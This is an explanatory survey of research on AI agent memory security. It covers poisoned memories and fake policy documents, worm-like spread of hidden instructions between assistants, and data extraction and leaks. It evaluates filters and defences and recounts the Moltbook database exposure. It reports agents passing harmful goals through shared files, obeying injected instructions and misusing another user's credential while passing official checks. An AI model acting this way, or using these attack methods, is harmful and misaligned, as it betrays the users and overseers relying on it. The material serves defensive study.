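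The researchers wrote 34 such conventions by hand, including definitions, rounding rules and ways of counting. They paired each with up to three related tasks that the agent, running GPT-4o, could complete correctly without the earlier conversation. With the convention in shared memory, contamination affected 59.6% of EHRAgent's runs on MIMIC-III and 70.7% on eICU. In a simulated Slack workspace, where the agent could see the whole conversation history, the rate was 57.4%. In one Slack case, the agent had told a user that the general channel was for official announcements only. It then posted another user's survey in a smaller channel, although he had asked for the channel with the most members.

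The researchers chose conventions that would conflict with the later tasks, so these rates do not mean that most ordinary requests to a shared agent go wrong. MINJA's success rates on the same agent and hospital datasets were 57.0% and 90.0%. The two experiments used different models and measures, so comparing them cannot show whether attacks or accidents are more dangerous. But since both can cause wrong answers about patients, a wrong answer is poor evidence that somebody attacked the system.

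If the shop's manager finds a false returns rule in memory, she should check the original request, the answer and the circumstances in which the rule applied before accusing the employee whose session produced it. A one-line note may omit all of these details, and without them a dishonest employee can describe a deliberate entry as a misunderstanding.

Many of these errors are also hard to notice. On eICU, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers. MIMIC-III has more complicated tables, which made faulty code more likely to break. On that dataset, 41% of the failures produced no answer, so the user could at least see that something was wrong.

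Yang and colleagues tried rewriting each exchange before storage to remove conventions that belonged to one user. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% on eICU and from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III. EHRAgent stores its code as well as the conversation, and the rewriting did not remove conventions from the code. For example, if a user had asked for rounded costs, the rewriting removed the instruction but left the rounding function, which the agent copied into later work.

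Giving each user a separate store would prevent this transfer between colleagues, but stored memories could still become unreliable. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes how routine conversations can gradually distort a personal agent's stored state and change its security-relevant behaviour, with no attacker involved.

### When agents share a store

An agent can also mislead the other agents in its team. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) examines a team of three agents, one of them hostile, that debate each task over two rounds and store records of the tasks they solve. In the ten tasks before the one it is targeting, the hostile agent tries to get a false correction into those records. On the target task, it tells the others that the correction applies.

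Keeping only successful work is therefore a weak safeguard, because a correct final answer does not mean that every note saved with it is correct. MINJA exposed the same weakness in RAP, which stored only requests it had carried out to the user's satisfaction, even though a user who is an attacker can be satisfied with a record that is unsafe for others.

Agents can also share a context without sharing a store. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested a system that sent the observations of two robots, Alice and Bob, to a language model in a single request. Hostile text placed only in Alice's observations affected Bob in three of five runs in one test and in all five in another. Sending each robot's observations in a separate request stopped the text from spreading, even though the robots still shared their task lists and memory. Each robot remained vulnerable to hostile text in its own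 observations. Five runs per condition are too few to estimate rates reliably, but the result suggests that developers should check what each request contains as well as who can read the store.

### From one private store to another

Separate stores prevent one agent from reading another's notes directly, but agents also write messages and documents that other agents can read. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals through their system prompts. The agents could save these goals for a later agent to pursue. When the researchers disabled the memory interface, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

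*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies personal assistants that have private memories and are connected only by the documents their users exchange. An attacker hides instructions in a report, and Alice's assistant saves the instructions to its memory when it reads the report. When Alice later asks for a handover note, the assistant includes the instructions in it. Bob's assistant reads the note and can then save the instructions and copy them into documents it writes for Bob.

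Assistants tend to summarise or omit parts of such instructions, so the copies get worse at each step. The main version of the attack avoids this by using an online service that the attacker runs. The assistant needs to remember only the attacker's goal and a short instruction to send every new document to the service, which inserts a fresh copy of the attack and returns the document.

The researchers built 36 simulated workplaces and households, each with three to twelve assistants, and ran the assistants on OpenClaw. They tuned the attack separately for each model until it survived a second hand-off in the development simulations, and then tested it on new goals, documents and tasks. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, it reached 60% to 80% of the assistants, in chains of up to eight hops. (The first hop is from the original document to the first assistant.)

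An infection also spreads more easily when assistants share more documents. Each assistant received an average of 1.2 documents from others in the simulations with the least sharing and 4.6 in those with the most. As a rough guide, an infection grows if each infected assistant infects more than one other. At 1.2 documents per assistant, more than 83% of shared documents must infect their recipients for this to happen, but at 4.6, about 22% is enough. The real thresholds would be higher, because documents that an assistant wrote before its own infection are harmless.

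The attack stopped when an assistant saved the goal but not the instruction to use the service, or saved the instruction but did not follow it. A company can also block this version by strictly limiting where its assistants may send data. The attack then has to rely on the assistants' own imperfect copies, and the 60% to 80% figure no longer applies. OpenClaw's default settings do not restrict web requests to a list of approved public sites. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites earlier research on coding agents in which an attack that spread through social media posts never reached a second hop.

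In that experiment, people still had to exchange documents and ask their assistants to read them. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) studies agents that reread a file of pending tasks on a schedule, without waiting for a user. If an attacker posts a message in a channel that such an agent follows, the agent may copy part of it into the task file. At the next scheduled reading, the text returns to the model's context and can lead the agent to post a message of its own. Another agent in the channel reads that message, saves part of it and continues the cycle.

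Zha and Wang tested three open-source agent programs in controlled conditions and reported a chain of three hops between different programs. Agents with few permissions could also persuade more powerful ones to act for them. They withheld the programs' names and the attack text while the developers worked on fixes, which is responsible but makes the results hard to check.

Anthropic fixed MemoryTrap, a flaw in Claude Code, by removing user memories from the system prompt. However, Zha and Wang found that models followed hostile text more often when the software loaded it as part of the user's prompt than when it appeared in the system prompt. They describe the two rates only as "high" and "lower", which is too little evidence for reversing Anthropic's change. The finding does suggest that developers should test where they place memories and not assume that models are less likely to follow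 text outside the system prompt.

Ordinary permission checks did not stop the worm, because each agent did only what it was allowed to do. Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated. It stops outsiders' text from returning to the model through a saved file, locks configuration files, keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory and limits risky actions after an agent has read outside material. They also prove that the design prevents this kind of spread, provided the software tracks all text an attacker has influenced. This is hard to do when models constantly summarise and reword what they read.

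### An experiment with 80 agents

Most of these tests follow an attack that the researchers designed to spread. Emergence AI, an American company, instead left groups of agents running for days and attacked them while they ran. *Emergence World* (2026) describes the company's platform, which lets researchers observe whether a compromise spreads and how the other agents respond. According to Inc. Russia, the company created eight virtual towns with ten agents each. Each of seven towns used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth used a mixture. Most of the towns ran for 16 days.

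Between the fourth and seventh days, the agents received a link to a malicious page from an unknown sender, then a similar message that appeared to come from another resident. A third message contained hostile instructions in its text. Agents in all seven towns that faced this attack recognised the danger and warned others, but some continued to interact with the material, and in several cases they saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried to open the malicious address again. A test that ended with the attack would have missed this attempt, although a single incident doesn't show how common such delays are.

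Techno-Science reports that none of the eight towns resisted all three types of attack: malicious instructions, false information and access to other agents' private memories. But Inc. Russia says that the town running Grok 4.3 shut down on its fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy, and that only seven towns faced the first attack. The eighth town's failure to resist is therefore weak evidence about its security.

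In the second attack, on the tenth day, the researchers showed every agent a forged memo from the town's administrator about a law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including their own world. No town's agents checked the memo before acting on it. The agents running on Gemini passed a law in response within 78 minutes. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) examines a related problem among agents that keep private memories and publish articles on a shared, searchable web. An agent that believes a false claim can publish it there, and others may then find the article and treat it as evidence.

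Several agents in the DeepSeek town investigated the memo and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. A company that finds a false memory may face the same problem, because deleting the original entry does not remove the copies that other agents have already saved.

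## Can filters recognise a poisoned memory?

The shop would have fewer copies to find if a filter stopped the false waiver early. A filter can inspect a note when the intake agent saves it, when the software retrieves it, or when the refund agent is about to act on it. Wrongly rejecting a genuine note does less harm at each later point. A filter that rejects a customer's new address when it is saved loses it permanently, one at retrieval loses it for one request, and one before payment only delays that payment. But the two later checks leave the poisoned entry in memory.

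### False statements that look ordinary

The weak-signal attacks that Dash and colleagues described are hard for filters to catch because they contain no command. The stranger's note, "This customer does not need a receipt", could just as well be an employee's record of a real waiver. To reject the note, a filter would need information about what the shop decided, which the note does not contain.

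Sharma tested a filter that combined a list of forbidden words, a measure of unusual text and a check for entries unlike the rest of the store. False company policies in ordinary business English got past it in all 15 scenarios. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that MemGhost evaded most of the defences they tried. Sharma also offers a proof that no fixed rule based only on an entry's content and the question can guarantee to stop an attacker who adapts to it. The proof overlooks a filter that rejects everything, which would stop the attacker but leave the agent without a memory. The argument is reasonable for a filter that admits useful notes, because the attacker can keep rewording a false statement until it resembles a useful note.

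Some harmful entries are true. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes agents that record an action they took, such as placing an order, and later treat the record as approval. If the refund agent once mistakenly paid without a receipt, an accurate note of that payment could have the same effect as the stranger's waiver.

A filter can at least search for a falsehood that staff have already identified, but agents reword what they read. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compared a search that looked for exact text, cited false sources and declared false beliefs with a grader that judged what each sentence asserted. On Llama models, the search missed 1,524 false statements. On a family of closed models, it correctly counted 405 statements as false, but also counted 839 that mentioned a false source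 without asserting anything false.

### A policy that nobody issued

*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested documents written to look like company policy. In the test, three agents gather data, summarise the rules and write a report for executives. An attacker uploads a document requiring such reports to include customer identification numbers, which the company's real rules prohibit. The software stores the document without recording who supplied it. When the agents later search for guidance, they find it beside genuine policies and give it the same authority.

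The researchers wrote or generated 70 such documents about finance and health care, and tested them in a store with 90 genuine ones. With their main model, gpt-oss-20b, 65 of the documents made the agents disclose prohibited identifiers more often than before. In 59 of those cases, the model's reasoning cited the document as its authority. The size of the effect depends on the measure. A word search found the identifiers in 19.5% of outputs, while a measure that included a second language model's judgement gave 87.7%.

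The paper's abstract reports that four safety classifiers detected nothing at 510 checkpoints, but its detailed results contradict this. IBM's Granite Guardian and ServiceNow's AprielGuard, whose training included memory poisoning, each flagged nothing at 508 checkpoints. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 30% of the final reports and 14% of the documents at upload. The paper also reports that 54 documents passed all four classifiers, but at most 49 could have passed if WildGuard flagged 30% of the final reports.

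All four classifiers did flag ten entries that imitated MINJA and AgentPoison, so they can recognise some attacks. Ahad and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy wording. When they reduced five documents to bare commands, WildGuard flagged four of them, but AprielGuard and Granite Guardian flagged only one each. This suggests that policy wording explains little of what those two classifiers missed, though the test covered only five documents.

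Researchers tested three methods for diagnosing agent failures on records of 64 harmful cases. One attributed every case to the model, another attributed half to the model and half to the memory, and the third gave no clear result for any of them. A company that trusted the first method would retrain the model and leave the poisoned document in the memory store.

Ahad and colleagues also argue that an audit of the model can never distinguish a poisoned memory from a badly trained model. This holds only if investigators ignore the memory. They could read the retrieved documents in the trace, delete a suspicious one and run the task again. The researchers automated this approach, removing entries one at a time until the harm stopped. It identified the right document in 21 of 24 usable attack scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. They adjusted the test over six rounds before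 reporting these figures, so results on new cases might be worse. The method also runs the task three times for each entry it removes, so it suits investigations better than routine screening.

It is unclear how far these results apply to other systems. The main experiments used only LangGraph with ChromaDB, and models with no more than 20 billion parameters. Four of five documents also worked in a small trial with another framework, AutoGen. The researchers wrote the documents to match the agents' searches, and the store was far smaller than most companies would have. Every case concerned an identifier in a report. A false refund rule might pass the same classifiers, but the experiments do not show how often a refund agent would obey it.

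### Why storage and action need separate tests

The difference between storing a false memory and acting on it also matters when testing defences. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) used a false compliance memo telling agents to forward all outgoing email to an outside auditor. The agent read the memo in one session, and three sessions later the user asked it to draft a project update. GPT-5.4 stored the attacker's address in all 40 runs but never sent anything to it.

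GPT-5.4 had sent no email to anyone, because the user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no project news, so this result does not show that the model would refuse a bad instruction it remembered. When Leong supplied the news and asked the agent to send the message, it copied in the attacker in all 20 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had leaked nothing in 40 runs, leaked in five and six of 20 runs respectively.

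Counting saved entries can mislead too. GPT-5.6 Luna used its save tool in all ten runs without storing the attacker's address. Claude Opus 4.8 stored the address in four of ten runs, each time as part of a security warning. A filter searching for the address would have deleted those warnings. A bug in an earlier version of Leong's test software also hid the problem by discarding the attacker's rule before it reached memory. GPT-5.1 leaked in none of ten runs with the bug and in all ten without it.

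Leong tested six defences on nine open models. The models stored the rule in every run, so the results show only whether the models later acted on it. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 88.6% of runs.

| Defence | Attack success | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two filters on the user's request | 88.9% each | The memo arrived in a retrieved document, which these filters never inspected. |
| Classifier on retrieved documents, built from 60 examples | 88.9% | It did not remove the memo in any of 360 runs. |
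| Small language model judging retrieved documents | 88.9% | It did not flag the memo in any of 360 runs. |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 77.8% | The whole improvement came from one model, whose result Leong could not reproduce. |
| Removing the tool that recalls stored facts | 11.1% | It stopped the attack on eight of the nine models. |

The last defence works by removing most of the memory's usefulness, a loss Leong did not measure. It also leaves the memo in the document collection, where some models that could no longer recall the rule found it again in further tests on Amazon's Bedrock service. One of them leaked in 39 of 40 runs.

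Larger models did better as judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged the memo all 50 times they saw it, and raised no false alarms in 50 readings of harmless compliance documents. But Leong used only ten harmless documents, and the memo asked for email to go to an outside address, which is easier to notice than a waived receipt. Leong also used the same memo every time, whereas some attackers refine their wording automatically. Leong cites one such attack, Trojan Hippo by Das and colleagues, which succeeded 85% to 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini.

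Some checks act on a memory after the agent has recalled it. Labelling the recalled rule as unvalidated had no effect on GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5.1, which both leaked in all 50 runs. A rule in the system prompt against following email instructions from memory prevented leaks in every GPT-5.1 run but in none of the GPT-4.1-mini runs. Leong also tried software that deletes forwarding instructions from a recalled memory, along with any email address that isn't in the user's current message. This stopped the attack on the three models that gave reliable results, but the software would also delete a supplier's address that the agent was supposed to remember.

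### Comparing memories with one another

A filter that cannot identify a poisoned note by its wording may still detect that it conflicts with other notes. A-MemGuard, which Qianshan Wei and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes this comparison each time an agent retrieves related memories. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), the software works out the reasoning each memory would lead the agent to follow, scores how far it diverges from the rest, and removes the memories whose reasoning departs from the consensus. It saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson", which helps the agent correct similar plans later.

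Suppose an employee asks whether a customer can return a kettle without a receipt, and the agent retrieves five notes. Four lead the agent to ask for a receipt, and the fifth leads it to give a refund. A-MemGuard removes the fifth because it conflicts with the others, although nothing in its wording is suspicious. If the shop had really granted this customer a waiver, A-MemGuard would remove the genuine note for the same reason, and might save a lesson against honouring the waiver.

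The method also needs enough independent records to compare. *MemForm* (2026) tested an adapted version that skips the comparison when there is only one record. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard resists attacks that inject a few records but fails once consistent forgeries outnumber the genuine ones. The paper promotes a rival defence, but the weakness follows from A-MemGuard's design. Agents that copy a false memory from one another could create the same majority without further effort from the attacker.

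Reported results for A-MemGuard vary widely. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports that it stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%. These figures are doubtful because the survey attributes A-MemGuard to different authors and describes a check made before memories are written. Ahad and colleagues found that it caught 7 of 14 poisoned documents and blocked 8 of 10 legitimate ones. They attribute these results to validators tuned to recognise explicit attacks. That explanation does not fit easily with a method based on consensus, and they may have tested a different implementation.

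Sharma tested a simplified version that has the model answer once with its memories and once without them, and uses the answer without memories if the two disagree. The attack succeeded in only 3.8% of 450 trials. But this version ignores a memory whenever it contains something the model did not already know, and providing such information is the main reason for having a memory. Sharma gives no figure for how well it answered ordinary questions.

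### Voting on random samples

Sharma's own defence, SMSR, has two parts. When the agent saves an entry through its normal route, a server attaches a code calculated from the text and a secret key. The software later ignores any entry without a valid code. In Sharma's tests, this cut the success rate of attackers who wrote directly to the database from at least 93% to zero. The check does not stop the stranger's email, because the server attaches a valid code to whatever the intake agent saves.

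The second part limits the influence of any single signed entry. The software retrieves 20 candidates, picks five at random and asks the model to answer using only those. It does this five times, with a new draw each time. A second language model sorts the answers into correct, malicious and neither, and the software returns an answer from the most common group.

If one of the 20 candidates is poisoned, a draw of five includes it 25% of the time. Sharma assumes the worst, that the model gives the attacker's answer whenever it sees the entry. The attacker then wins if the entry appears in at least three of the five draws:

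P(at least 3 of 5) = 10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

This result is SMSR's certificate, an upper limit on the attack's success rate no matter how persuasive the poisoned entry is. It depends on the attacker not having the secret key and on few of the candidate entries being poisoned. The limit rises to 40.2% with two poisoned entries and to 68.4% with three. Keeping it below 10% would require 39 candidates with two poisoned entries, or 57 with three.

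The certificate also assumes that the second model sorts the answers correctly. Sharma's scenarios specified both the right answer and the attacker's, but the shop's software would have neither. A smaller gap is that the proof counts only the cases where at least three draws contain the poison, but with three groups, two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones.

The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials with 20 genuine memories and one poisoned entry, which was below the limit. The success rate was 37.8% in a store with ten genuine memories and 92.7% with three poisoned entries. SMSR cut the success rate of a query-only attack on a live agent with 20 genuine memories from 65.3% to 5.3%.

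Each question needs ten model calls instead of one, but running them in parallel keeps the response time to about double. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. Sharma ran 80 trials with such questions across four settings, so if the trials were split evenly, the drop is a single question out of 20.

The loss could be much larger for facts the agent records only once. If a customer's new address is in only one of 20 candidates, it too appears in a majority of the draws only about 10% of the time, so the agent would usually fail to give it. SMSR is better suited to information that many entries repeat, such as a general returns policy.

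### False alarms and lost memories

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when poisoned entries are rare. Suppose a large company's agents save 10,000 entries a day, of which five are poisoned. A filter catches 95% of poisoned entries and wrongly flags 2% of the others. On an average day it flags 4.75 poisoned entries and about 200 harmless ones, so

P(poisoned if flagged) = 4.75 / (4.75 + 199.9) ≈ 2.3%

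Staff would have about 205 alarms to check each day, of which about five would be real. At three minutes each, the checks would take more than ten hours. If the software deleted flagged entries without a review, the agents would lose about 200 useful memories a day.

The company could adjust the filter, with results like these (the rates are again invented):

| Setting | Poisoned entries caught | Harmless entries flagged | Alarms per day | Poisoned entries missed |
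|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 0.1% | 14 | One a day |
| Medium | 95% | 2% | 205 | One every 4 days |
| Strict | 99% | 10% | 1,004 | One every 20 days |

The strict setting catches one more poisoned entry every five days than the medium setting, but it also flags 800 more harmless entries every day. That is about 4,000 extra false alarms for each additional catch. These would probably involve unusual notes, such as exceptions and corrections, which are often the ones an agent most needs to remember.

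Small tests cannot show which setting a real filter resembles. The medium filter could flag no more than about 0.05% of harmless entries if at least half its alarms were to be real. The judges that Leong tested raised no false alarms in 50 readings, but even if each reading had been of a different document, the true rate could still be about 6%, or 600 false alarms a day.

The company can run fewer checks by focusing on notes that are about to affect something important. If 100 payments a day depend on a stored note, a check with the same 2% error rate would wrongly stop about two of them. An employee can review those by looking up the receipt policy or asking who granted the waiver.

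## How do memories and logs leak?

An attacker can also steal information from the shop's memory without changing it. The memory contains genuine notes about customers' addresses and purchases, and the logs hold even more. The attacker can ask an agent for this information, read the store or log directly, or infer what an agent remembers from its answers. Ordinary users can try asking and inferring, but reading the store or log directly usually requires a fault in the software around the agent or access the attacker already has.

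### Asking the agent

MEXTRA, an attack that researchers described in 2025, requires only the ability to send requests to an agent. *MRMMIA* (Chen, Pang and Wang, 2026) credits the work as the first study of extracting data from agent memory. Like MINJA, MEXTRA targets agents that reuse past requests as worked examples. The attacker sends a request that brings some of these examples into the context and asks the agent to return them. The request must ask for the stored text in a form the agent can output, because many agents produce code or operate a website instead of replying as a chatbot would. The researchers measured success by the past users' requests they recovered, which can themselves be sensitive, for example if a doctor named a patient.

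*ADAM*, an attack from 2026, chooses its questions more systematically. It estimates what kinds of records the memory holds, revises the estimate after each reply, and uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to choose the next question. Its success rate reaches 100% in some tests, but Lin and colleagues explain that an attempt succeeds if it recovers at least one record the attacker has not seen before. The rate therefore does not measure how much of the memory the attack recovers.

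Suppose the shop's store holds 10,000 notes. An attacker who makes 100 attempts and gets one new note each time has a 100% success rate but obtains only 1% of the notes. A second attacker makes 20 attempts, fails in half of them, and gets 100 new notes from each of the other 10. This attacker has a 50% success rate but obtains 10% of the notes.

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test. The researchers plant a random string in one session and later try to recover it in three ways: asking for the secret directly, asking what the agent remembers about the user, and imitating a developer's debugging command. An attempt counts as a leak only if the reply contains the exact string. This rules out lucky guesses but misses paraphrased leaks.

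The limitation affects one of the main results. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), the same paper under another title, reports that summarising conversations before storage greatly reduced extraction with little loss of personalisation. However, a summary could easily omit a random string but still mention a customer's illness.

Users may not know how much an agent could reveal about them. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, found that asking about specific attributes recovered about 20% more stored memory than users could find on the memory pages or by asking the general questions the platforms suggest. If the shop's manager checks only the memory page before sharing an agent with her staff, she may underestimate what they can learn from it.

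### When one search covers everyone's memories

An agent that searches all users' memories together can leak one person's notes to another even if nobody tries to trick it. Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, a study that traced leaks between users to this pooled retrieval. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) explains that the leaks happen because the search selects entries mainly by similarity and no rule limits who may receive them. A customer-support agent can therefore retrieve billing notes intended only for finance agents.

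The blog post *My Financial Agent Knew My Kid’s Rocket League Rank* is one household's account of memories leaking between its several OpenClaw agents. A memory plugin extracted facts from each conversation and stored them in a single table. Because the table had no column for the agent that owned each fact, every agent automatically received the others' memories, and the financial agent received details such as what a family member ate for breakfast.

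In MemLeak's experiments with synthetic users, an ownership check at any of three points blocked the leak.

| Where the check is | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In the store | Keeps each user's entries in a separate partition | The software files an entry in the wrong partition. |
| In the search | Uses ownership labels to exclude other users' entries | An entry has a missing or incorrect label. |
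| On the search results | Removes other users' entries before they reach the model | Most results belong to others, so the user gets few or none. |

When software derives one memory from another, the new memory can lose its owner label. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a bug in which Alice writes that she is meeting someone at three o'clock, and the software extracts this as a separate fact. Her note listed her as its owner, but the extracted fact had a blank owner field. The access rules treated entries with no owner as system entries, which everyone may read. The developers caught the bug before it exposed any external user, and fixed it with one line of code that copies the owner from the original note. A safer default would have been to hide entries with no owner.

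Pooled memory can also lead an agent to use a colleague's account. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studied agents whose shared memory held several users' credentials, with no attacker involved. In 29 runs, the agent passed the test's official check while using another user's token, so a developer who checked only task success would have missed the problem. The misuse happened mainly when memory lacked the user's own credential for an app and held exactly one belonging to someone else, worded as if it were the user's. It almost disappeared when the user's own credential was also present.

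An agent can withhold a protected record and still reveal information about it in its reply. In examples from *GateMem* (2026), some systems correctly withheld or redacted a protected medical chart but revealed or confirmed its type in the accompanying reply. Systems with stricter retrieval also sometimes refused people who were entitled to the information. Lin and colleagues cite a similar trade-off in another evaluation, HEAMS, where a policy that limited recall reduced leaks but also left out information the agent was allowed to share.

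### Leaks through tools

An agent that retrieves only the right user's memories can still send them to the wrong place. Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) describes Memory Heist, an attack in which instructions on a web page induce the visiting agent to hand over data about its user, without the attacker having to communicate with the agent directly.

*Isolated but Exposed* (2026) presents SPORE, an attack by someone who controls one of the agent's tools. The agent's long-term memory and its list of tools appear in the same prompt, which the model uses to choose a tool and fill in its parameters. Anything the model copies from memory into a parameter goes to the tool's operator. SPORE also uses the memory to persist across sessions, so it can extract more records over time.

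SPORE recovered up to 80.0% of the records with no limit on how often users triggered it, and 47.0% with only 20 triggers. These figures are shares of records, so SPORE's 47% may represent a much larger leak than ADAM's 100%. The researchers also linked extracted records to particular people through OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets users give a service limited access to their accounts.

Separating users' memories does not prevent this, because the agent is reading the correct user's store. The shop can reduce the risk by restricting what each tool accepts. For example, the software can reject any input to a parcel-tracking tool that isn't a parcel number. Tools that search the web or send mail are harder to restrict because they have to accept free text.

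### Confirming a suspected memory

Membership inference tests whether a system holds a record that the attacker already has in mind. Suppose a shop employee suspects that a neighbour bought a blood-glucose meter there and returned it in March. Confirming this alone could reveal that the neighbour has diabetes.

Chen and colleagues' attack, MRMMIA, starts with the exact statement to be tested. A second language model writes several questions, each about one detail, such as the item, the date or the shop, and gives the other details as context. It also asks how the agent knows. The agent might guess one detail from related memories or general knowledge, but it is less likely to guess them all. When the attacker can see only the replies, the score is essentially an average:

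score = (match₁ + match₂ + … + match_K) / K

K is the number of questions, and each match measures how well a reply agrees with the statement. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the statement is in memory.

The researchers tested the attack on two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, with three sets of conversations and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took the stored and absent statements from the same users, which made the two groups harder to tell apart. With a threshold that wrongly identified 1% of absent statements as stored, MRMMIA found between 45.2% and 91.4% of the stored ones, while simply asking about each statement found none.

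The simple method does much better on the area under the curve (AUC), a common summary measure that is roughly the chance that a stored statement scores higher than an absent one. Its AUC was 0.97 on one dataset with Mem0. A method can therefore rank statements well overall and still be useless to an attacker who can't tolerate often mistaking absent statements for stored ones.

Even MRMMIA is better for confirming a suspicion than for testing many guesses. If the employee tests 1,000 plausible statements and ten are in memory, a false-positive rate of 1% would give him about ten false matches and between 4.5 and nine real ones on average, so fewer than half of his matches would be correct. If he tests one statement that he already considers 50% likely to be in memory, a match raises that probability to at least 97%.

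The black-box attacker, who sees only the agent's replies, still needs access to an agent that uses the victim's memory. Chen and colleagues study memory stores that belong to individual users and assume the attacker cannot read other users' memories, so the attack does not let one customer probe another's separate store. The shop's employees have the necessary access because they share a memory. The strongest attacker in the study is a developer who can see debugging logs and retrieved memories, but someone with that access could often just read the entry.

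Agents may also reveal memories when no one is testing them. Lin and colleagues cite simulations in which agents repeated personal attributes or took them for granted in ordinary replies. Users' responses reinforced the stored profile, giving the agent more to reveal later.

### The Moltbook database

An attacker needs none of these techniques if the database is open. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents publish posts and exchange private messages. Its founder said that AI had written all the code. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors in January 2026 and within minutes found a way to read and change its entire production database.

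Moltbook used Supabase, a service that hosts databases and lets web pages query them directly. The site's code, which every visitor's browser downloads, contained a database key. Supabase designs these keys to be public, and they normally do little more than identify the project. The protection comes from row-level security, database rules that determine who may read or change each row. Moltbook had not set these rules, so the key gave anyone full access. Fortune (2026) noted that visitors did not have to log in.

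Neither the household's memory table nor Moltbook's database restricted whose records a request could reach. The family's agents could see one another's memories only if they were part of the same installation, but anyone on the internet could access Moltbook's records.

Wiz found that Moltbook had exposed about 4.75 million records, including about 35,000 email addresses and authentication tokens for 1.5 million agents, which belonged to only about 17,000 human owners. The exposed data also included 4,060 private conversations between agents, stored without encryption. In some of these, agents had shared credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text, so the leak also exposed accounts at other companies.

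The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that an attacker could use an agent's token to edit or delete posts and add malicious content. The open database also let an attacker change posts without a token. Wiz proved this by editing an existing post, and warned that an attacker could have placed prompt injections in material that thousands of agents read. Some of those agents might then have saved the content to their own memories.

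Moltbook made the repairs in several rounds. Wiz reported the missing rules at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook secured the tables of agents and owners by 23:29 and the private messages by 00:13. At 00:31, Wiz found it could still change every post, because the first fixes had blocked reads of the sensitive tables but not writes to the public ones. Moltbook closed that gap at 00:44 and secured the last exposed tables at 01:00, just under three hours after the report.

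Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, so others may have too. Closing the database would not stop someone who had already copied a token from using it. Moltbook would have to invalidate the old tokens and issue new ones, and the owners of the OpenAI keys would have to replace those separately.

### Why logs reveal so much

A stolen trace can reveal information that the agent never told anyone. The refund agent may need only two lines to tell an employee that it has paid a customer. But the trace of that run contains the prompts and tool output, which can include notes about other customers that the search returned, or a token that a tool printed in an error message.

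Logging can also defeat an ownership check. Suppose the software removes another customer's note from the search results before passing them to the model. If it logs the results before removing the note, the note remains in the trace. Developers need to log the results after the check or protect the trace as strictly as the memory store.

Traces may also leave the company. The *Agent-Memory Protocol* paper warns that prompts, retrieval results and cached traces reveal people's identities to outside providers. A company that uses a hosted tracing service depends on that provider's security as well as its own.

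In January 2025, Wiz also found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat history and secret keys.

Monitoring software can have its own flaws. OSV lists one in MultiAgentMonitor, which keeps a file for each agent it monitors. It built each file's path from the agent's identifier without checking the identifier, so an attacker who could choose the identifier could make it use a file outside the intended folder. According to the OSV entry, this could expose system prompts and conversation history and, on a system shared by several customers, leak one customer's data to another. The usual fix is to reject identifiers that contain path sequences such as `../` and to confirm that the final path is inside the permitted folder.

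### What safer records cost an investigator

Redaction removes or replaces sensitive text before the software saves it. Lin and colleagues describe MemPrivacy, which does this on the user's device. The cloud service receives placeholders that show only the type of information removed, such as "name" or "address". The list needed to restore the originals stays on the device, so a thief who copies the cloud records does not get it.

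An investigator tracing the false receipt waiver would want the sender's address and the exact wording of his email. If the software had replaced every address with the same placeholder, she could not tell whether one stranger had sent ten emails or ten customers had sent one each. Giving each address its own consistent placeholder would let her tell senders apart, and she could ask for the original only when she needed it. But it would also let a thief link all the records about one person, and anyone who stole the list matching placeholders to addresses could identify that person.

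Redacting notes one at a time can also miss facts that an agent can infer only by combining notes. One note might record that a customer cannot receive parcels on Tuesdays because she is at a particular clinic, and another that the clinic treats addiction. An agent that reads both could infer that she is being treated for addiction. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests this risk with 288 synthetic cases and six memory systems. It finds that the connections between details from different sessions matter more than which details are visible, so checking each note separately is inadequate.

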